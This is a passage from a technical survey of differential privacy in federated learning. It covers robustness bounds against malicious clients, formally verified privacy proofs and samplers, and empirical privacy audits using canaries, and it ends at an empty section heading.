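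CAFCOR assumes that the server follows the protocol, that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that gradients have a known maximum length. Allouah and colleagues tested it with 100 clients whose data came from the same distribution. With five malicious clients and no collusion, it reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the malicious clients shared their seeds with the server, accuracy on the digits fell by 8 points. Ordinary training with local noise reached about 30% at most, even without an attack.

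These results used weak privacy settings, with ε between 26 and 40. Even analysing the Gaussian noise as a whole, rather than through a single ε, the lowest of these values allows a membership inference advantage above 0.95. The experiments show that the filter still works with this much noise, but the models had little protection against membership inference.

### Protecting single records

An earlier bound covers clients who want to protect each record from a curious server, instead of everything they hold. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that if each client has m records, the excess loss is at least of the order of

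d / (ε² · n · m²) + (f/n) / (ε² · m²) + (f/n) · G²

apart from logarithmic factors. The terms are the costs of privacy, of the interaction and of poisoning. Unlike in the user-level bound, more data per client helps. Ten times as many records make the first two terms 100 times smaller, because each record is then a smaller part of what the client sends.

The interaction is f/d times the privacy term, where f is the number of malicious clients and d is the number of model parameters. It is negligible with 10 malicious clients and 431,080 parameters, the model size used in the CAFCOR tests. But this assumes the best possible aggregation rule. With the median, the guaranteed interaction is d times larger, so 10 malicious clients would make it 10 times the privacy term.

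The 2023 rule that achieved the optimal order compares every possible way to leave out f clients, which is impractical even for leaving out 10 clients of 100. CAFCOR's filter gives a similar guarantee in practical time. The lower bound holds only for very small ε, below about 0.02 for ten hospitals with 1,000 records each.

Both this work and CAFCOR assume that gradients are bounded. This is false even for the average-stay model, where a hospital's gradient grows without limit as w moves away from that hospital's average. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for record-level local privacy without assuming bounded gradients. Its algorithm also combines two kinds of momentum with clipping and robust aggregation. The tradeoff is that the guaranteed error can depend on how bad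 the starting model was.

Islamov and colleagues also show that the published error for an earlier method, DP-BREM, is smaller than the lower bound allows. They attribute the contradiction to an assumption that clients' momentum vectors are independent and come from the same distribution, which is unrealistic when clients hold different data.

### Effects on new data

The bounds so far concern the loss on training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* that, with malicious clients, adding noise for privacy narrows the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data only when privacy is already strong. When privacy is weak, adding noise widens the gap, even though noise often prevents a model from depending too much on single records.

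Their explanation starts from membership inference, since malicious clients who detect a certain record can switch to a different attack. The effect on the model is the product of two quantities:

- the probability that the inference succeeds, which falls as noise increases
- the damage the malicious clients can do once it has succeeded, which grows with noise because honest updates are more spread out and the robust rule tolerates larger deviations

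When privacy is weak, the inference often succeeds regardless of the exact amount of noise, so the growing damage has the larger effect. With enough noise, the inference rarely succeeds, and the gap shrinks towards zero.

Boudou and colleagues observed this rise and fall in simulations with seven clients, usually including one malicious client, and 200 records per honest client. It appeared for simple classifiers on synthetic data and handwritten digits, and less clearly for a neural network on colour photographs. A model with a small gap can still be poor, since too much noise makes it perform equally badly on old and new data. According to Boudou and colleagues, the privacy levels people use in practice usually fall in the range where more noise widens the gap.

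### Attacks on private training

Experiments confirm that private training can remain open to poisoning. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods in which clients add the noise. Attacks tailored to the server's defence could significantly reduce the model's accuracy, even when the server used a trimmed mean or a variant of Krum.

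Backdoors can also survive defences when clients add noise to protect individual records. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this noise can help poisoned updates pass as honest ones. Its backdoors worked 90.3% of the time on average against six published defences, and every countermeasure tested reduced the model's accuracy or its privacy.

These results are compatible with the certificates of Xie and colleagues, which use differential privacy to prove that a prediction survives malicious clients. Local privacy limits how much an honest client's message reveals about its data, but not how much a malicious client's message can affect the model. The certificates depend on that second limit, which a trusted server enforces by clipping every update and adding the noise itself.

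The number of attackers also matters. In their first tests, Li and colleagues used 120 clients and made a fifth of those in each round malicious. With average scores of 0.9 and 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, as in the earlier example, a certificate against 24 malicious clients, a fifth of the total, would need a user-level ε of about 0.06. The noise required would probably ruin a model trained by so few clients. The record-level ε of 1 in those tests gives no comparable guarantee, because a malicious client can change all its records and ignore the training program.

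ByzULDP has a trusted server, but its privacy definition does not directly give a certificate because it considers only changes in honest clients' data. In the published algorithm, the clients do the clipping, and a malicious client can skip it. If the server also clipped every message to length C, replacing an honest message with a malicious one could not shift the trimmed mean further than a change in honest data could. The group-privacy argument behind the certificates should then apply to ByzULDP.

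## Machine-checked proofs of algorithms, protocols and code

Most of the guarantees so far rest on proofs written and checked by hand, which can contain mistakes, as the impossibly small error bound for DP-BREM shows. Even a correct proof covers only the algorithm on paper, and the program that trains the model may behave slightly differently. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq reduce the first risk. An author writes out a proof in complete detail, and a small program checks every step. This reduces the second risk only if the proof is about the code that runs.

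### Where hand-checked privacy has failed

The sparse vector technique finds which of many statistics exceed a threshold. *LightDP* (Zhang and Kifer, 2016) uses it as its main example because many published versions turned out not to be private.

A correct algorithm can also leak through its random numbers. Theorems about noise usually assume real numbers, but computers store floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. Suppose a program publishes a count plus noise, and its crude sampler can produce only multiples of 0.3. If it publishes 10.3, the true count may be 10 but cannot be 11, because 11 would need noise of −0.7. This single output rules out a dataset with a count of 11, so no finite ε holds. Real floating-point gaps are far smaller and less regular, but attackers can exploit them too. Mironov pointed this out in 2012, and de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) note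 in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* that other researchers have since developed a series of attacks based on his observation.

A more recent problem concerns how DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, averages gradients. DP-SGD works like differentially private federated averaging but clips the gradients of single records. The usual theorem covers the noisy sum of these gradients, which the program then divides by the expected batch size. Dividing by a constant is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the expected batch size depends on the number of records, which changes when someone joins the dataset.

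Suppose a dataset grows from 1,000 patients to 1,001, and every round uses all the records. The noise in each parameter then shrinks by 0.1%. This change is too small to detect in one parameter, but with a million parameters, an attacker who knows the other records can estimate the noise level to within about 0.07%. That estimate alone gives the attacker a membership advantage of about 0.5 in a single round, even if the new patient's gradient is zero. With a million patients, the effect would be negligible.

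Recent versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, round the expected batch size down to a whole number before dividing by it. Adding one record usually leaves this divisor unchanged, but it can occasionally raise it from 99 to 100, a much larger change than would occur without rounding. Wang and colleagues attacked four published implementations on small datasets and measured more leakage than the usual theorem allows. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor without looking at the data.

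### Comparing two runs

Proving a program private involves comparing its runs on two neighbouring datasets. The simplest case is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise from a two-sided exponential distribution. In its integer version, the probability of noise z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|).

Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of its infected patients. The true count is 10 without a certain patient and 11 with them, and ε is 0.5.

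| Published count | Noise if the true count is 10 | Probability | Noise if the true count is 11 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | 14.9% | −2 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0 | 24.5% | −1 | 14.9% |
| 11 | +1 | 14.9% | 0 | 24.5% |
| 12 | +2 | 9.0% | +1 | 14.9% |

In every row, one probability is e^0.5, or 1.65, times the other. The general proof pairs each run that has a count of 10 and noise z with the run that has a count of 11 and noise z − 1, so both publish the same number. Since |z| and |z − 1| differ by at most 1, the probabilities of the two noise values differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Adding up the probabilities over any set of published numbers gives the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

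Pairing the noise like this is known as aligning it, and it also works for harder programs. Take a sparse vector program that goes through several counts and stops at the first one that reaches a threshold of 4. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and of scale 4/ε to each count. It publishes only whether each noisy count is below the noisy threshold. One patient can change each count by at most 1. Zhang and Kifer give this example:

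| | Threshold | First count | Second count | Third count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, value + noise | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Run 2, value + noise | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Published in both runs | | Below | Below | Not below |

The alignment raises the threshold noise by 1, leaves the noise unchanged for counts below the threshold, and raises it by 2 for the count that reaches it. The first change adds ε/2 to the privacy loss and the last adds 2 × ε/4, so the total is ε however many counts came before. Simple composition would add ε/4 for every count, which gives no finite bound because the number of counts isn't known in advance.

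The alignment also shows why small edits are dangerous. If a programmer lets the program continue after the first count that reaches the threshold, each later count that reaches it adds another ε/2 to the privacy loss, and the proof that the total is ε fails.

### What the tools automate

Zhang and Kifer's programming language, LightDP, encodes the alignment in its types. A variable's type gives the difference between its values in the two runs, which is 1 for the threshold noise. The type checker confirms that both runs produce the same output, then rewrites the program to add up its privacy loss in an ordinary variable. A standard verification tool can then prove that this variable never exceeds ε.

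LightDP can also search for the alignment with the smallest privacy loss. In the sparse vector program, raising the threshold noise by 2 and the noise of the last count by 3 would also work, but the privacy loss would be higher, at 7ε/4. The programmer had to supply only two annotations, one about the loop and one about the final result. The main limitation for machine learning is that LightDP handles only δ = 0, which rules out Gaussian noise.

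Other type systems track sensitivity, or how much a value can change when one record changes. Clipping limits each gradient's length, so a type checker can use this limit to bound the sensitivity of the gradients' sum, then calculate the ε and δ that result from adding noise. Duet, a 2019 language, can express private gradient descent this way. Both Duet and a later language, Jazz, support several definitions of privacy, including zCDP.

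| Tool | What it works out | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| LightDP | The alignment, and which alignment is cheapest | The program and a few annotations |
| CheckDP | Either a proof or a counterexample | The program and the claim |
| Duet and Jazz | The privacy cost, from the types | A program in the tool's own language, with type annotations |
| CertiPriv and EasyCrypt | Whether the steps of a proof are valid | The proof, including how the two runs correspond |

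CertiPriv is a Rocq library that provides a logic for relating two probabilistic programs. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), researchers later used EasyCrypt, a tool for cryptographic proofs, to verify the sparse vector technique in a similar style.

These tools verify programs written in their own languages, but most people train models with ordinary Python libraries. De Medeiros and colleagues add that the earlier tools generally assume perfect random noise and accept basic facts, such as the composition theorem, without proof. An error in either would undermine every proof that relies on it.

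### SampCert

De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert to verify those foundations. It contains over 12,000 lines of Lean proof and includes programs that generate whole-number Laplace and Gaussian noise using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The proofs show that each program produces every whole number with exactly the probability given by its mathematical formula. They also show that adding this noise to a count gives the stated ε or ρ, and that composition and post-processing behave as expected.

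Loops are the difficult part, because a sampler may in principle run forever. One simple sampler flips a biased coin until it fails and returns the number of flips. If each flip succeeds with probability t, the sampler should return n with probability (1 − t)·t^(n−1). The proof uses a version of the loop that stops after a fixed number of passes. It shows that the probability of returning n is correct after n + 1 passes and that further passes do not change it. The unlimited loop therefore returns each n with the correct probability.

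Verification also made the code easier to optimise. SampCert has two Laplace samplers, one faster for small amounts of noise and the other for large amounts. Because both are proved to sample from the same distribution, the program can switch between them without affecting any privacy proof. The resulting Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation by the algorithm's inventors.

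Amazon Web Services uses these samplers in its differential privacy products. The proofs do not cover everything between the theorem and the running service:

- To run the Lean programs directly, users have to trust 57 lines of C++, and the operating system has to supply truly random bytes.
- Amazon instead translates the samplers into Dafny, another verification language, and from there into Python. Users have to trust this translation.
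- The time a sampler takes might reveal something about the noise. De Medeiros and colleagues leave this for future work.
- Amazon has not deployed SampCert's verified queries, only its samplers. If the surrounding software underestimates how much one person can change a result, correct noise will not protect them.

SampCert might suit federated learning because clients already round their updates to integers for secure aggregation. But if each client adds a share of discrete Gaussian noise, the sum is not exactly discrete Gaussian, so the theorem for a single sample doesn't directly cover distributed noise.

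A proof about a sampler also doesn't show customers whether a company used that sampler in a particular training run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses this problem by using protected hardware to monitor the training.

### The search for a verified training loop

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have verified a complete private training loop in the form that people use. The closest attempt is probably Sato's October draft, *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026). Its 18,043 lines cover Gaussian noise, random selection of records, clipping and repeated training steps. Rényi differential privacy is the family of definitions that includes zCDP, and the library has verified rules for converting it to ε and δ.

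Let q be the probability of selecting a record in each round, C the maximum gradient length after clipping and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Sato proved that, at a Rényi order α > 1, the privacy loss in one round is at most

ln(1 − q + q · e^((α − 1) · 2αC²/σ²)) / (α − 1)

and that the losses add up over the rounds. The proof works for any gradient function, so a client's whole update could probably take the place of a record's gradient. That would give a user-level guarantee.

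The verified algorithm adds fresh noise to each selected record's gradient and updates the model immediately, whereas standard DP-SGD adds noise once to the sum of the batch's gradients. The proven bound on privacy loss is loose. When the noise is large, selecting 1% of the records lowers the bound per round by a factor of about 100, compared with about 10,000 in the best known analyses of DP-SGD.

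Together, these differences make the theorem impractical. Suppose each of 1,000 rounds selects about 100 of 10,000 records, and the goal is ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Sato's theorem requires noise of about 60C for each record, which adds up to about 600C over a batch, while the clipped gradients add up to a length of at most about 100C. DP-SGD needs noise of only about 2.4C for the whole batch, according to a standard approximation.

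Sato also reports a gap in a well-known lemma about random selection. The counterexample uses a dataset with one record. If the algorithm does not select that record, it adds no noise and returns exactly zero, which reveals that the record was left out. DP-SGD adds noise even to an empty batch, so the counterexample affects the variant Sato studied but does not refute the usual analysis.

The proof is about real numbers and has no accompanying executable program. It also treats the step size as a constant and defines neighbouring datasets by replacing a record, not adding one, so it wouldn't detect the problem with the divisor in Opacus. SampCert has verified code but no training loop. Combining it with Sato's proof of the training loop would require a whole-number version of that proof, or a proof that rounding does little harm.

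Work on existing software is also under way. The OpenDP library, which began as a collaboration between Harvard and Microsoft, collects a written proof for each of its components. According to Sato, Feng has formalised some of the library's functions in Lean.

### Models of federated learning

*Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage* (Kammüller, 2025) describes federated learning in Isabelle as a system that moves between states. A state records how the data is divided among the clients, the current model and gradients, and which clients have finished the round. A transition distributes the data, completes one client's local step or, once every client has finished, lets the server average the results. The motivating example is a swarm of satellites learning from temperature measurements.

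The privacy property comes from non-interference, a classic requirement that secrets should not affect what an outsider can observe. Take two states that training can reach from the same starting point. Their datasets differ in one element, and their models are w₀ and w₁. The property requires

Pr[training reaches w₀] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training reaches w₁]

A composition theorem states that if each client's gradient satisfies such an inequality, the averaged model satisfies the property with the same ε.

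The inequality here compares two different outcomes, whereas the usual definition of differential privacy compares the probability of the same outcome under two datasets. The formal definition also seems flawed, because none of the published transitions changes the dataset. Two states reached from the same starting point would then always have the same dataset. The condition that their datasets differ would never hold, so the property would be true of any training, whether or not it is private.

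Even if someone repaired the definition, the theorem would still assume the hardest part, which is that the clients' gradients are private. Nothing in the model ensures this, because its clients neither clip their gradients nor add noise. The model also leaves out malicious clients and requires every client to finish, although phones often drop out.

Kammüller also argues, in a pen-and-paper proof, that an attacker's advantage equals 1 − e^(−ε). For ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0, this is a valid but loose upper bound. At ε = 1 it gives 0.63, while the bound from the membership game is 0.46.

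Some formal work on federated learning covers only communication. In *Correct orchestration of Federated Learning generic algorithms*, Prokić, Ghilezan and colleagues (2023) modelled two versions of a Python framework, one with a server and one without, in CSP, a notation for processes that exchange messages. They then used the model checker PAT to explore the states that three nodes could reach, and confirmed that the nodes never get stuck waiting for each other and that training always finishes.

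Because messages can arrive in any order, a node in the version without a server may receive a reply to its own model before it has received all the other nodes' models. It has to store early replies and process them later.

Prokić and colleagues wrote the models by hand and assumed that the learning functions always finish. They left out the learning itself, so they could not address privacy. The published model without a server also contains an apparent error. Each of the three nodes should read two stored replies, but the model lowers the node count by one after the first, so each node stops after one reply. Training still finishes and no node gets stuck, so the checks pass. The checks also can't show whether the Python program makes the same mistake.

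### Secure aggregation

The security proof for secure aggregation also compares two programs, the real protocol and a simulator that is given only the sum. Its simplest step uses the same kind of alignment as the proof for the Laplace mechanism. If a client's value rises by 2, lowering its mask by 2 gives the same message with the same probability, because all masks are equally likely.

EasyCrypt supports cryptographic proofs, including steps that replace a pseudorandom mask with a truly random one. A complete proof of secure aggregation would have to cover any number of clients, dropouts at every stage and colluding clients.

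Tamarin and ProVerif usually treat encryption as unbreakable and search for ways an attacker could intercept, alter or replay messages. They seem well suited to checking that a lying server cannot collect both kinds of secret share for the same client, which would let it unmask that client's update. They are less suited to proving that the server learns only a sum, because that depends on arithmetic and probabilities.

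No computer-checked proof of a secure aggregation protocol for federated learning seems to have appeared in any of these tools by December 2026. New protocols still come with proofs on paper. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses one to argue that an accepted record of a round implies correct aggregation. *PRoVeFL* (2026) bases its confidentiality and integrity claims on two standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems.

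A machine-checked proof of the protocol would still apply only to a formal model of it. The software that implements the protocol also has to convert updates to whole numbers, generate keys and handle lost connections, and a mistake in any of these could expose an update. A server could also still carry out the attack of sending different models to different clients.

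## Measuring leakage with privacy audits

A proof that training is differentially private sets an upper limit on ε, whether a person or a proof assistant checked it. A privacy audit estimates a lower limit. The auditor attacks a real training system, measures how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with that success rate. If this ε is higher than the one the system's owner claims, the proof, the code or the settings contain a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists bugs that researchers found in implementations of DP-SGD and of private synthetic data. Verified code could prevent some of these bugs, but an audit also works on ordinary, unverified Python programs.

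### From an attack to a lower bound

Differential privacy guarantees that TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ for every membership inference attack. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Applying the same argument to the answer "non-member" gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), and auditors use the larger of the two bounds.

The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of trials. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it, and the attack says "member" for 330 of the first group and 11 of the second. The observed rates, 33% and 1.1%, suggest an ε of 3.4, but part of that may be luck. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard method for calculating confidence limits for a proportion, gives a TPR of at least 0.30 and an FPR of at most 0.02, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. For a negligible δ, ε is then at least ln(0.30 / 0.02), or about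 2.7. The result is consistent with a claim of ε = 4, but a claim of ε = 2 is almost certainly false.

The auditor should choose the attack's threshold before looking at these trials, since picking the best-looking threshold afterwards inflates the result. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes auditing software from Meta that is designed to find lower bounds on ε, but has a simple option whose result is not a valid lower bound. This option resamples the attack's scores and reports the upper end of the 95% interval for ε, at whichever threshold makes that highest. The resulting figure can serve as a cautious warning, but it cannot show that a claimed ε is false.

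The number of trials also limits what an audit can show. Even a perfect attack on 2,000 models would prove only that ε is at least 5.6. Proving that ε is at least 8 this way would take about 22,000 models. Training even 2,000 models is impractical in federated learning. Gboard's Japanese model took 38 days to train, so 2,000 training runs in a row would take about 208 years.

### Canaries and a single training run

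Differential privacy has to protect even the most unusual record, so auditors plant easily recognised records called canaries, such as pictures with false labels. The auditor chooses at random which canaries go into the training data. Otherwise the attack might succeed only because members and non-members are different kinds of records, as with the women's incomes that were easier to predict. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) identifies this randomisation as the key assumption of earlier audits and proposes a method that doesn't need it.

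Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many training runs with many canaries in one run:

1. Prepare m canaries and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train one model on the real data and the included canaries.
3. Score each canary, for example by how small the model's error on it is.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
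5. Count the correct guesses and calculate the smallest ε that could plausibly explain them.

If δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), as in randomised response. Suppose the auditor guesses for 100 of 1,000 canaries and gets 90 right. If ε were 1.6, the chance of at least 90 correct guesses would be just under 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6.

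The hard part was proving this calculation valid, because all the guesses depend on the same model and so are not independent trials. Group privacy covers changing m records at once, but it gives a bound that is far too weak. Steinke and colleagues showed that independent coin tosses are enough. A high number of correct guesses is no more likely than if the auditor had attacked randomised response separately for each canary, apart from a correction of at most 2mδ.

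In a test on an image classifier with a proven upper bound of 4 on ε, an auditor with access to every training step found that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

### Why one run finds less

With the best canaries and enough runs, an audit that retrains the model many times can get as close to the true ε as the auditor likes. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that this is not true of one-run audits in general. They give three examples in which ε is infinite but a one-run auditor does little better than chance:

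- **An algorithm publishes one randomly chosen record.** The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the others. Since a convincing result needs many guesses, most of them have to be blind.
- **An algorithm publishes all its data with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing.** In a single run, the auditor will probably see nothing. On average, 50.5% of guesses are correct.
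- **An algorithm publishes only whether the number of ones in its data is odd or even.** Anyone who knows all the other records can work out the last one, but an auditor who has randomised every record knows none of them.

The last problem is called interference, which Keinan and colleagues consider a particularly serious obstacle to auditing DP-SGD. It also affects the hospitals' average-stay model. An attacker who knows 99 of the 100 stays can calculate the last one, but an auditor who has tossed a coin for every stay cannot.

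An audit's result also depends on the auditor's access. In a white-box audit, the auditor sees the model and gradients throughout training and may insert artificial gradients. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only add training records and examine the finished model. *UniAud* (2025) reports that black-box audits that use a single training run are much looser than white-box ones and can understate the risk, especially when the auditor adds more canaries.

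### CANIFE's crafted canaries

A whole client is the natural canary for user-level privacy. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) measures leakage from the noisy sum of updates in a round. The attacker is a client that can choose its training data but must run the normal training program on it. The server is honest and uses secure aggregation.

The attacker designs one training record, z, whose gradient g(z) will stand out in the sum. It first simulates other clients using data similar to theirs and computes their updates uᵢ. It then adjusts z to minimise

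Σᵢ (uᵢ · g(z))² + max(C − ‖g(z)‖, 0)²

where C is the clipping limit. The first term makes the canary's gradient perpendicular to the other updates, so that they do not hide it. The second keeps the gradient from being shorter than the clipping limit. For images, the attacker adjusts the pixels directly. For a model trained on Shakespeare, the procedure produced lines of verse with random characters scattered through them. Designing a canary took at most ten minutes on a laptop.

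To detect the canary, the attacker takes the dot product of the noisy sum and the canary's own update. With C = 1, the result is centred on 0 if the canary was absent and on 1 if it was present, but the privacy noise makes the two cases harder to tell apart. Maddock and colleagues froze the model at regular intervals and repeated the round 100 times with different clients, including the canary each time with probability one half. They converted the attack's success rate into an ε for that round, and then into the amount of noise that would give this ε. They used a privacy accountant to combine these noise levels into a total ε for the whole run.

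The measured ε per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical value. A model trained on photographs of celebrities had a proven ε of 50, but its total measured ε was about 6.

This total is an estimate, not a lower bound. The accountant assumes that clients are selected independently at random, which is rarely possible with phones. With 100 trials, the method can report at most 3.89 for any round. The frozen rounds also use clients' time without improving the model, although Maddock and colleagues suggest ways to avoid this.

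### Random directions

Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) skip the design step in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so they add canary clients that each pick a random direction. Whenever a canary client takes part, it sends an update in its chosen direction at the maximum permitted length.

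After training, the auditor calculates the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model's parameter vector. For a canary that never took part, the cosine's distribution is known and close to a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of parameters. With 4.1 million parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.0005. If the cosines of the canaries that did take part are noticeably higher, the model has retained information about individual clients. The auditor fits a second bell curve to these cosines and calculates ε from how easily the two curves can be told apart.

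For a single noisy sum, Andrew and colleagues proved that this estimate approaches the true ε as d grows. In simulations with a million parameters and a true ε of 3, the estimate averaged 2.96. The method does not depend on how the server selects clients, as long as canaries join the same way real clients do. A company could replace the updates of a small fraction of its real clients with canary updates.

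A variant covers attackers who see the noisy sum in every round. It records each canary's highest cosine across all rounds and compares it with the highest cosines of canaries that never took part.

Andrew and colleagues tested both versions on a model that predicts the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions. They added 1,000 canaries to 341,000 real clients, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Each client took part once. The table also gives lower bounds they calculated from the same cosines at 95% confidence.

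| Proven ε | Estimate, all rounds visible | Lower bound, all rounds visible | Estimate, final model only | Lower bound, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the estimate is higher than the proven upper limit. The estimate depends on fitted bell curves and can be too high, so exceeding the limit doesn't expose a bug. Only the lower bounds could refute a claim, and with 1,000 canaries they cannot exceed 6.24.

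The last row shows how much the result depends on the attacker's knowledge. The proven ε of 30 covers an attacker who knows which round the client took part in. In that round, the canary stands out by about 4.3 standard deviations. The auditor's test does not use the round number. It looks for the highest value across all 2,048 rounds, where noise alone typically produces a peak of about 3.4 standard deviations. A malicious client who saw its victim's phone connect to the server would therefore have a much better chance than the estimated ε of 2.7 suggests.

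Canaries that took part up to eight times gave sharply higher estimates, which supports limiting how often a phone may contribute.

Andrew and colleagues also compared their method with CANIFE on pictures of clothing, using a model with a proven ε of 34.5. CANIFE's estimate of 0.88 was too low, because a separate attack showed that ε was at least 1.82. Andrew and colleagues' method gave an estimate of 6.8, which is possible but not proven.

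| | CANIFE | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor controls | One client's training record, and repeated test rounds | The updates of many canary clients |
| What the auditor sees | The model and the noisy sum in audited rounds | The final model, or the noisy sum in every round |
| Other requirements | Data similar to the clients', and independent random selection of clients | A model with many parameters, and canaries that join as real clients do |
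| Effect on training | Extra rounds with a frozen model | A little extra noise |

### Getting more from the same run

Recent work has narrowed the gap between measured and proven values, partly by changing the statistics. Because a single (ε, δ) pair describes most training algorithms poorly, an f-DP audit tests a curve of permitted error rates, such as the curve for Gaussian noise, which has a single parameter μ. In the earlier example, with a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.02, μ must be at least Φ⁻¹(0.30) − Φ⁻¹(0.02) = 1.53. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 7.2 instead of 2.7. But the higher figure is valid only if the algorithm's true curve has the assumed shape, and a bug could change that shape.

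In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine this approach with a better treatment of guesses that the auditor chooses to make. The 100 most confident guesses out of 1,000 should be more accurate than 100 chosen at random, and their method calculates how much more accurate for a given amount of noise. It reached the proven ε for several standard ways of adding noise, including Gaussian noise with random selection of records. This seems compatible with the limits that Keinan and colleagues proved, because better statistics can get more out of a set of guesses but cannot restore information that interference has hidden. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin tosses as a message sent through a noisy channel. It also works out when a single run is enough, and its method caught privacy violations in faulty implementations.

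Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, stop turning scores into yes-or-no guesses. At each of T training steps, their auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in a canary's direction, then adds up the results and divides by √T. Let q be the probability of selecting a record at each step, C the clipping limit and σ the standard deviation of the noise in the measured direction. The scores then follow approximately these bell curves:

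- Canary absent: mean 0, variance σ²
- Canary present: mean √T · q · C, variance σ² + q(1 − q)C²

With 10,000 steps, q = 0.01 and C = σ = 1, including a canary raises its score by one standard deviation. An auditor can learn little from a single score, but can estimate the shift to within about 0.12 with 500 canaries in each group. The auditor then calculates the lowest ε consistent with the uncertainty in both curves. For an image classifier with a claimed ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of 6.7, compared with 4.7 for an earlier f-DP audit and 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues. An implementation that claimed ε = 5 but actually had ε = 8 would probably pass both older audits and fail this one.

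The bound assumes that the canary's gradient always has length C and that other records' gradients have no component in its direction. Canaries that are artificial gradients along a single parameter meet the first condition exactly, and experiments supported the second. Someone who can only add ordinary records cannot use such canaries.

Researchers have tried to find better canary records for black-box audits. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate how small changes to the canaries would affect the finished model, then adjust the canaries to make their presence easier to detect. In some settings this more than doubled the measured ε. Canaries optimised on a small model without privacy noise still worked on larger models trained with DP-SGD.

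In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) object that this method can use up the computation a one-run audit saves, and that it ignores interference between canaries. If two canaries are similar, training on one also lowers the model's error on the other, so the auditor may wrongly guess that both were included. They start with records that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect each other's, then make the model's internal representations of these canaries less similar. Their audits found more leakage than audits with earlier canaries, using as little as a hundredth of the computation.

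Few of these advances have been applied to user-level privacy. One exception, *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026), audits Private Evolution, a federated method for generating synthetic text. The server sends every client the same 8,192 candidate texts, and each client votes for those most similar to its own texts. The server sees only noisy vote totals, which it uses to choose and generate the next candidates. The auditor replaces 64 candidates with probes that should attract the votes of a canary user, then checks the totals for signs of that user. The audit sets the attack threshold using separate trials, and each final test uses a million simulated trials with the canary user and a million without.

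| Audit | Unit of privacy | Claimed ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, yes-or-no guesses | Record | 8 | 3.3 |
| Image classifier, earlier f-DP audit | Record | 8 | 4.7 |
| Image classifier, Gaussian scores | Record | 8 | 6.7 |
| Private Evolution, canary user with random strings | User | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Private Evolution, canary user with real texts | User | 1.7 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
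| Private Evolution, real texts and no probes | User | 1.7 | 0.25 to 0.27 |

The difference between random strings and real texts may reassure typical users, whose votes resemble everyone else's. But if someone writes in a rare language or stores passwords in their notes, their data may be more like the random strings.

### What a low result leaves open

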